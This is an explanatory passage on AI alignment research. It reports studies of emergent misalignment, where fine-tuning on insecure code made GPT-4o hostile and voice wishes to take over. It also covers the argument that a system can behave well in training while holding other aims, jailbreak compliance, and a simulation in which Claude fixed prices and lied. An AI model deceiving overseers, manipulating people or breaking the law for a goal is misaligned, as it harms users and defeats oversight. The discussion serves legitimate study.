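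One commenter suggested a premise that could make the conjecture hold. A model can read only a limited amount of text, so it eventually loses access to the early evidence of good behaviour. If it always starts from the original odds and can see only the last ten turns, the probability of the bad character never falls below 1.2%, and each further turn has about a 0.24% chance of being bad. Half of all conversations would contain a bad turn by about turn 260, and nearly all would eventually.

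But the chatbot also forgets bad turns. After ten good turns in a row, the last bad one is out of view and the odds return to 1.2%. With these numbers, a bad spell lasts about 42 turns on average and a good one about 424, so the chatbot is in a bad spell only about 9% of the time. The chatbot gets stuck with the bad character only if that character also stops pretending once it has shown itself, as the commenter's example assumed. Nardo accepted that the transitions "aren't inevitable" but kept the weaker claim that a limited memory favours characters who can reveal themselves in a few words.

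A single bad turn may not prove much either, because good characters sometimes pretend to be bad. A commenter gave the example of Captain Renault, the corrupt policeman in *Casablanca* who turns out to be on the hero's side. If the good character in the example misbehaves on 1% of turns, one bad turn at the start raises the probability of the bad character to 69%, and ten good turns after that lower it to 21%.

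Nardo pointed to Bing, which turned hostile in many published conversations and did not become friendly again in any of them. But people share the conversations that go wrong, and they usually end them soon after the hostility starts. A commenter who used Nardo's jailbreak to get one harmful answer from ChatGPT found that it went back to its usual manner at the next request, though this was not a rigorous test.

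### Training a bad habit into a good chatbot

Stronger evidence about good and bad characters came in 2025, when Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and does not warn the user. The resulting model was hostile on subjects unrelated to programming, writing that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a small set of questions the researchers had selected, and about 6% of the time on a wider set. The original GPT-4o gave none on the selected questions. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones emergent misalignment.

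A control model trained on secure code did not become hostile, so the training procedure alone did not cause the change. Another was trained on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it for a computer security class. It did not become hostile either, so the code alone did not cause the change. The remaining difference was what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

Marks and colleagues explain the result as an inference about the Assistant's character. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more likely. The same kind of inference can happen when the training data shows no malice. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds then said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 1870s and the 1880s.

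Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for this change of character inside GPT-4o by comparing its internal features before and after training on bad examples. The feature that controlled the hostility most strongly, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening this feature made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

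Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar directions for "evil", flattery and making things up. They could break the direction for evil down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Prompts and training both moved a model along these directions, which suggests that training on bad examples works partly like a very persuasive prompt.

These experiments support part of Nardo's argument. They show that a model links bad traits together, so a little training in one can bring out the others. The hostile models still gave acceptable answers most of the time, as a mixture of characters would. But Betley's main experiment did not test whether earlier training in good behaviour had made the bad character easier to reach. Testing that would require training a chatbot and its own base model on the same examples of insecure code and comparing the results. Wang's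 repair with a few hundred examples also counts against the idea that a model gets stuck in a bad character, at least when developers can train it further.

The control with the security class has become a training method called inoculation prompting, which Wichers et al. and Tan et al. described in 2025. Developers who can't remove a bad behaviour from their training examples change the prompts so that the user asks for it. Marks et al. compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praising a child for real bullying teaches the child to be a bully.

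Suppose that a model gives a 95% probability to a careful Assistant, 4% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. Without a request, they write insecure code 0.1%, 20% and 50% of the time. One example of it raises the probability of the malicious Assistant from 1% to

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.5}{0.95\times 0.001+0.04\times 0.2+0.01\times 0.5}\approx 0.36$$

If the user asks for insecure code and all three would write it equally often, the example is no evidence about the Assistant, and the probability stays at 1%. If exposure to bad code simply damaged a model's values, we would expect the same harm in both cases.

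### Is anything behind the character?

The experiments on hostile chatbots do not settle whether the network has aims apart from those of the characters it plays. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this.

| View | What the network is like | What could override the Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | An alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons | The agent's own goals |
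| Actor | A human-like character who is playing the Assistant | The actor's goals, if the actor is unfaithful to the part |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks | The choice of character |
| Narrative | The teller of a story in which the Assistant appears | The plot |
| Operating system | A neutral engine that runs characters | Nothing with goals, though filters and errors can change the output |

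On the router view, a chatbot could mislead people even if none of its characters is lying. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and as Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers then train it to answer well but deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob for questions about the Olympics. An inspector who examined both characters would find nothing wrong with either, because Bob doesn't know the results and Alice never gets the question.

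Marks and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows preferences outside the Assistant's own replies. They wrote the start of a user's message that offered the model one of two tasks depending on a coin toss. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 combinations of tasks that Claude likes and dislikes, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task. The base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal probabilities.

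The experiment rules out the idea that a chatbot is a pure predictor with no preferences outside its character's replies, since the result of a user's coin flip does not depend on what Claude would prefer. It is weaker evidence of a shoggoth, because the preferences that showed up were the Assistant's own, and a creature with alien aims would have no obvious reason to share the Assistant's dislike of poisoning people. Marks and colleagues give other possible explanations. Post-training may have made the Assistant's traits more common in everything the model writes, or the model may have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would prefer.

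Outside the chat format, Claude mostly continues text as a base model would, though it refuses to complete some texts, such as a recipe for a biological weapon. The character can also break down within a chat. When given only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote many lines of code, apparently because it took the message for part of a program. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues found that a chatbot asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times could eventually begin to produce text that resembled its pretraining data. In these cases, the model behind the mask produced more web text and showed no sign of a plan.

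Marks and colleagues take the ordinary continuations as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, but they say that their observations overall do little to settle which view is right. Their main tests were on their own company's models. A hidden agent that acted only in rare situations could pass these tests, so finding no sign of one is reassuring mainly about everyday behaviour.

The evidence best supports a version of the drawing in which the monster is a crowd of characters. Developers can replace the character in front with surprisingly little training, which supports the claim that the cover is thin. So far, though, when the cover has slipped, another character or plain text has appeared, both learned from people. No experiment described here has found aims that belong to the network and to none of its characters. Even without such aims, a character's own aims can do harm.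 In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximize a business's profit, it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations.

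## Does a model's grasp of human values make alignment easier?

Claude Opus 4.6, which fixed prices in that simulation, could probably have explained why price-fixing is wrong. Language models learn a great deal about right and wrong by predicting what people write. From 2020 some alignment researchers hoped this knowledge would make it easier to build AI with good aims, because developers would only have to direct a system towards something it already understood. Others replied that understanding human values had never been the hard part, since a system can know exactly what people want and still pursue something else.

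### Finding values inside a predictor

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth asked what would happen if developers continued to add data and computing power and keep whatever seemed to work. He estimated about a 10% chance that this would produce AI aligned with human values. He thought that even these odds might be better than those of several more elaborate plans, including HCH.

Wentworth had no doubt that a good enough predictor of people would contain their values in some form. For example, a simulation of every molecule in a crowd would predict everything the crowd did, including what people did out of love or a sense of fairness. But nobody could use it to make an AI pursue people's values, because nothing in the simulation marks which patterns of molecules those values are. Wentworth used the word "embedding" for the missing rule that would pick the values out of the larger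 model.

A simulation of a forest wouldn't label which parts are trees, but neural networks trained only to predict often develop a simple internal signal for "tree", such as the activity of one unit. This happens in networks of quite different designs. Wentworth explained this by proposing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that keeps the information about a thing that still matters far away from it and drops the rest. The exact position of a molecule in an oak makes no difference to someone across the field, because the random motion of the air wipes out its effect. A network can't track every molecule, so it predicts better with the concept, and Wentworth expected most good predictors to learn it.

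Wentworth thought that people have values much as trees have branching patterns, though both are messy inside. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

Some image classifiers rely more on an object's texture than on its shape, which is a problem for the idea of natural abstractions because people find shape more natural. Wentworth thought the reliance on texture came from training on still pictures and from a network design that favours repeating patterns. He considered differences between cultures a more serious objection. He later became more confident, at 85% or above, that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but was less sure that values themselves are. In that case, a model could have clear concepts of pain and friendship without a single concept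 of what is good.

### A narrow window for feedback

Even if human values had a simple embedding in the system, developers would still have to get the system to aim at them. They would train it on data about what people want, such as ratings, which is only a stand-in for people's values. Raters make mistakes, so a system that fits their ratings perfectly has learned what looks good to them rather than what they value. Wentworth hoped that the data would be too poor for the system to learn the raters' quirks, so that its existing concept of human values would be the easiest way to predict the ratings.

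Suppose a system compares three explanations of its ratings. Raters might reward answers that are good, answers that are politely worded, or answers that look good to them. Politeness is 5 bits simpler than goodness, but it is wrong about 30% of answers. "Looks good to raters" is 20 bits more complicated than goodness, because it includes a description of their mistakes, and it differs from goodness on another 2% of answers. Some ratings are also wrong at random.

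| Ratings that are wrong at random | Goodness overtakes politeness after | "Looks good to raters" overtakes goodness after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 ratings | 390 ratings |
| 40% | 140 ratings | 8,500 ratings |

With noisier ratings, the system takes longer to become aimed at goodness but then stays aimed at it for longer. In both rows, this window closes after about 60 times as many ratings as it took to open, so noise shifts the window later without making it proportionally wider. The window is wider if raters seldom make the same mistake, or if their mistakes are hard to model.

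Those mistakes may be easy for a language model to represent, since predicting web text teaches it how people misjudge things as well as what they value. If describing the raters' mistakes takes only one extra bit, the window in the top row ends after 20 ratings. OpenAI collected over a thousand times that many for InstructGPT.

Wentworth said that the window might not exist, and that most training objectives would miss it. He thought developers might still find one that worked by trying many and keeping the systems that seemed to do what people wanted. This method would also favour systems that only appeared to work, and he expected such deception, intended or not, to be the main way the plan would fail. He gave feedback a 10–20% chance of finding the embedding if there was a simple one. Multiplied by the 70% chance that a simple one existed, that gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate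 of about 10% in the short term. For the long term, he suggested perhaps half his short-term estimate.

The approach was attractive because, if it succeeded, the system would pursue human values themselves, whereas HCH can be no better than the people in it. Wentworth thought this would matter most when one AI system helps to design the next, since a system that had learned to look good would build a successor that was better at it. But developers would have no sure way to tell which kind of system they had.

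### Richer data and cheaper models of people

In June 2021 Leo Gao applied Wentworth's argument about predictors in general to language models. Gao was a member of EleutherAI, an online group that was building an open counterpart to GPT-3. He worried that a model might learn patterns in text without representing the people and things behind it. Such a model could write just as well, so the problem would not show in its output, but it would have no internal representations of those people and things that developers could use as a target for alignment. It might also fail suddenly once the world changed enough.

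Gao's answer depended on what he called the resolution of the data, which is higher when fewer possible states of the world are compatible with it. If the data contains only Wikipedia articles, the simplest way to predict them is to learn how their words go together. If tweets are added, a model that does this has to start almost from scratch, because tweets share little with encyclopedia articles beyond grammar. A model that represents people and how they turn thoughts into words can reuse most of what it has learned.

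Suppose a network needs 10 units of capacity to learn the word patterns of each kind of text, while a model of people takes 40 units plus 2 for each kind. For one kind of text, the word patterns take 10 units and the model of people takes 42. The two are equal at five kinds, and at twenty the word patterns take 200 units and the model of people only 80. Gao compared this to a coin toss. A random number generator is enough to predict a list of heads and tails, but predicting a sharp video of the toss might require simulating the coin.

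Wentworth had to hope that human values are a natural concept for a network. Gao argued that developers can make a concept more natural by choosing the data, for example by adding text in many languages, images or video. One limit he saw was that people leave out much of what they see when they write, so it may be easier for a model to learn what people think about an event than to learn about the event itself.

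He suggested several ways to extract a usable target from such a model. Developers could train it further on ratings, look for the relevant part of the network, or search for a prompt that brings the target out. Like Wentworth, he put the chance of success at around 10%, because many things had to go right. He wanted the target only for a weakly aligned system that could help researchers solve the harder problem, and he warned that it might fail if a powerful system tried to maximise it. A commenter on his post had the same doubt. Software that searches for the image a classifier scores as most dog-like produces a grotesque mass of dogs, and a search for the plan a language model rates most highly might go wrong in the same way.

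### Early tests of moral knowledge

Gao suggested that researchers could try a small version of this plan with ETHICS, a dataset Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had released in 2020. It contains more than 130,000 examples of moral judgements about justice, duty, character, well-being and everyday behaviour. In the everyday part, a model reads a first-person story and decides whether the narrator did something clearly wrong.

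The team trained RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, on these examples. It got about 90% of the everyday stories right on the ordinary test and about 63% on a harder one, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-3, with only a few examples in its prompt, scored about 73% and 66%. RoBERTa's large drop suggests that it had partly learned surface cues. GPT-3's results are better evidence for Wentworth and Gao's view, since it beat guessing on both tests without being trained on the dataset.

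All these scores measure how well a model predicts other people's verdicts. A confidence trickster could do well on the same test.

### Who had said that values were hard to specify?

GPT-4 made the question urgent, because it could discuss moral problems sensibly and usually did what people meant. Several people asked whether MIRI's researchers, who had long argued that alignment is extremely hard, should now be more hopeful. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky had imagined a magical wish-granting device that is asked to get someone's mother away from a burning building and throws her out of it instead of carrying her to safety. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, who led MIRI, had used the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room when Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron.

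Soares said that getting a model to state human values had never been the hard part. He recalled that in late 2021 or early 2022, staff at an AI company had suggested testing whether language models had trouble with ethical questions, and he had predicted they would have no more trouble with these than with other questions. He thought most of the problem was aiming a powerful system at anything at all. He had estimated that this made up 80% or more of the problem, and that choosing what to aim it at made up the rest.

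Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) disputed this account of the history. Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected AI to fail to understand people. But he distinguished an AI's understanding from people having a function they can consult to find out how good an outcome is. A system that merely understands might lie or stay silent when asked. GPT-4 does answer such questions, and Barnett thought its judgements were approaching an average person's.

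| What a system can do | In the case of the burning building | GPT-4 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what people value | It knows that you want your mother alive and unhurt | Both sides accepted this |
| Judge outcomes on request | It ranks rescue plans sensibly when you ask | Barnett: close to an average person |
| Pursue those values reliably | It carries her out safely even when nobody is checking | Barnett did not claim this |

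Barnett quoted Yudkowsky and Soares describing the specification of values as a serious difficulty, separate from making a system pursue what its designers specify. Soares, for instance, had treated the two as separate problems in the 2017 talk. Barnett argued that if GPT-4 had made specification easier, MIRI should be somewhat more hopeful, even though making a system care about those values was still unsolved.

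Yudkowsky replied in the comments that, since 1996, he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting which outcomes people would approve of. He thought the complexity of values mattered because designers have to get all of it into a system's preferences, not just its predictions. He compared the progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might need good bearings, but they are no reason to expect that anyone can build one.

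Yudkowsky is right that his position did not require machines to keep misunderstanding people, but some evidence suggests that he expected them to understand language very late. In 2010 he praised another writer's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, acknowledged that neither of them had predicted models as good with language as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. They were wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive, and years of working with weaker systems that can converse are useful to researchers even if the final problem is the same.

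A year later Barnett called his own wording careless and restated the point. He wrote that around 2015 many people on LessWrong had feared that an AI would follow a flawed goal literally and to the extreme, and that language models usually don't treat instructions that way. This is a sound reply to the story of the broom, but it doesn't cover a system that understands the instruction and has another aim.

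### Asking the model what is good

One reader summarized the dispute as a question of how long a description of human values designers would need to get into an AI. If the values are complicated, the description would have to be very long and exact, and it would not get there by chance. But if a language model already knows the values, the description could be as short as an instruction to ask GPT what is good. Barnett thought this was a reasonably accurate summary of his position.

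A critic replied that an instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever picks up is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Other commenters found the comparison unfair. A stranger on the telephone lacks the context and is far too slow to consult on every decision, while developers can build a language model into the system that makes the decisions. That difference matters for practical use but helps less with the problem Gao's commenter had raised, since a planner powerful enough to fool human judges might also find plans that fool the language model.

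Another reader pointed out that the two sides also meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant the answers people give when asked what is right. MIRI's researchers often meant what people would want after long reflection, with more knowledge and better arguments. Soares thought that answers to ordinary dilemmas reveal little about this. He doubted that a model trained only on text from before 1990 would come up with alignment researchers' later proposals if asked what superintelligent machines should do.

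Barnett answered that an AI for limited tasks, such as curing a disease, needs only ordinary judgement, and that Yudkowsky had himself advised building such systems first. Barnett has the stronger argument on that narrower goal. A system that judged side effects as well as a sensible person does would avoid most of the disasters in the old stories, if it acted on its judgement.

### Why knowing might not lead to caring

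Most of the remaining disagreement was about that proviso. One of MIRI's defenders argued that reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs. A mistake about chemistry makes experiments fail, and the habits of reasoning that correct it also help with economics. Bad preferences don't cause such failures, because a cruel system can predict the weather as well as a kind one.

A sceptic replied that if half of the training examples reward good conduct, the training loss penalises bad conduct just as it penalises bad predictions. The defender answered with the example of a system that wants only to calculate digits of pi and has worked out that behaving well during training will help it do so later. It gets the same reward as a system that cares about behaving well, so the reward doesn't favour either one. The example shows that a system can behave well in training and still have bad aims,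 but not how often training would produce such a system.

Another commenter suggested that this depends on how much simpler one goal is than another, because training tends to find the simplest system that does well. Suppose that a small model needs 40 extra bits to pick out human values among everything it represents, and 30 bits to pick out some other long-term goal. A larger model understands the world better and needs only 12 bits and 2 bits. Human values have become much easier to specify, but the other goal is still 10 bits simpler. If each extra bit halves the odds that training finds a goal, the other goal is still about 1,000 times as likely to be found.

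Several people doubted that predicting and preferring are so distinct in a chatbot. GPT-4 acts by producing text, so predicting what a helpful assistant would say also helps the user. Children may learn morals similarly, by predicting how other people will react and acting on those predictions. If a model behaves as it predicts a good character would, knowing more about good people should improve its behavior for as long as it keeps writing as that character.

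### The alien actress

Zack Davis's *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023) presents the dispute as a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir compares GPT-4 to a captured alien forced to act in a play. The alien can learn an obedient character's lines, but that doesn't show she isn't planning to rebel after the show.

Simplicia answers that the alien had her own drives before anyone taught her the part, whereas a language model starts with nothing and learns from examples of how people do things. She cites a small network that learned to add in a system where the numbers wrap around after 58, like the hours on a clock. It trained on 80% of the 3,481 possible sums and then got the rest right. There are more than $10^{1,200}$ ways to fill in the missing 696 answers, so a theorist who hadn't seen the result might have thought correct addition extremely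 unlikely. The network learned a proper procedure for addition because training heavily favours some solutions over others.

The addition example refutes the argument that a goal must be unlikely because so many other goals are possible. It is weaker evidence about values, because every sum has one right answer, including the sums the network never saw, and the researchers could check them all. By contrast, nobody can check how a system will behave once it is able to deceive the people checking it.

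One reply to Davis objected that Doomimir's image assumes what it is meant to show, that there is somebody inside GPT-4 with goals separate from those of the characters. In *The Standard Analogy*, a later dialogue, Simplicia complains that Doomimir won't accept "We train for X and get X" as a step in any plan, although deep learning works that way all the time.

Quintin Pope had made the optimists' case more boldly in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He expected AI systems to occupy a small region of the space of possible minds, close to humans, because they use processes similar to ours and learn from human text. In "AI is easy to control", published that November, he and Nora Belrose added two arguments about training.

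Belrose and Pope argued that developers have far more influence over a network than parents or governments have over a person. Developers can read and change every parameter, and training adjusts all of them towards the behaviour developers reward. Belrose and Pope also argued that human values must be fairly simple, because nearly everyone in a society shares them and children pick them up within a few years, so a model should learn them early, before it can scheme. They put the risk of an AI takeover at about 1%.

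Their argument about children is a good reply to the claim that values are too complicated to learn. But developers can have access to every parameter without understanding what the parameters do, and they can only reward behaviour that they can observe and judge correctly. The argument also assumes that a model which learns values early will adopt them, but some children learn early what their teachers disapprove of and still do it.

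### Evidence from 2026

Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) came close to testing knowledge and conduct separately. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on different mixtures of text. One mixture included many additional synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, and another included documents about AI systems that behave badly. The team then gave the models scenarios in which an AI must choose what to do, and counted how often the models chose the harmful option.

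The documents about good behaviour cut harmful choices from 45% to 9%, while the documents about bad behaviour increased them. Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them. All the models were trained on a large amount of ordinary human writing about right and wrong, so they probably knew about equally well what people value, but they had learned to expect different behaviour from an AI. The result supports Gao's idea that developers can shape a model's concepts by choosing its data, and it is evidence against the hope that moral knowledge alone will lead to good conduct. However, the models were small, and choosing an option in a written situation is easier than behaving well over a long task.

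Jailbreaks also show that a model may not act on what it knows. A chatbot that can explain why a request is dangerous may still carry it out when the user presents it as part of a story. In 2023 a commenter who largely shared MIRI's view granted that language models do care about people's preferences, but said the difficulty was making powerful systems care robustly. Developers could change the commenter's mind by building a model that resists jailbreaks without separate input and output filters. They had not done so by February 2026, when the LessWrong post "Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default" appeared.

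The title is partly right. Wentworth's plan requires a system that pursues human values wherever they apply, and a system that drops them when someone tells it a story does not do this. But inner misalignment usually implies that the system has a stable goal of its own, and a chatbot that users can redirect with clever prompts shows little sign of one.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, made a different pessimistic argument in "Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI" (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He accepts much of what optimists believe about language models. He thinks they behave fairly decently because they imitate people, who are often kind without calculating what they will gain. But he expects superintelligence to come from systems that choose actions for their results, as AlphaZero does. He thinks such systems would not be kind unless designers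 made them so, and that nobody knows how to do that. They would understand people very well and use that understanding to manipulate them.

This argument depends on how much of a future system's ability comes from imitation. So far, reinforcement learning has mostly strengthened abilities that models already had from pretraining, which supports the optimists for now. Claude's price-fixing supports Byrnes, because an instruction to maximise profit was enough to make the model fix prices even though it presumably knew the law. Researchers could track any change by asking a model, at successive stages of reinforcement learning, to judge a situation morally and then putting it in that situation as an agent. If Byrnes is right, the model's moral judgments should stay good while its behaviour gets worse.
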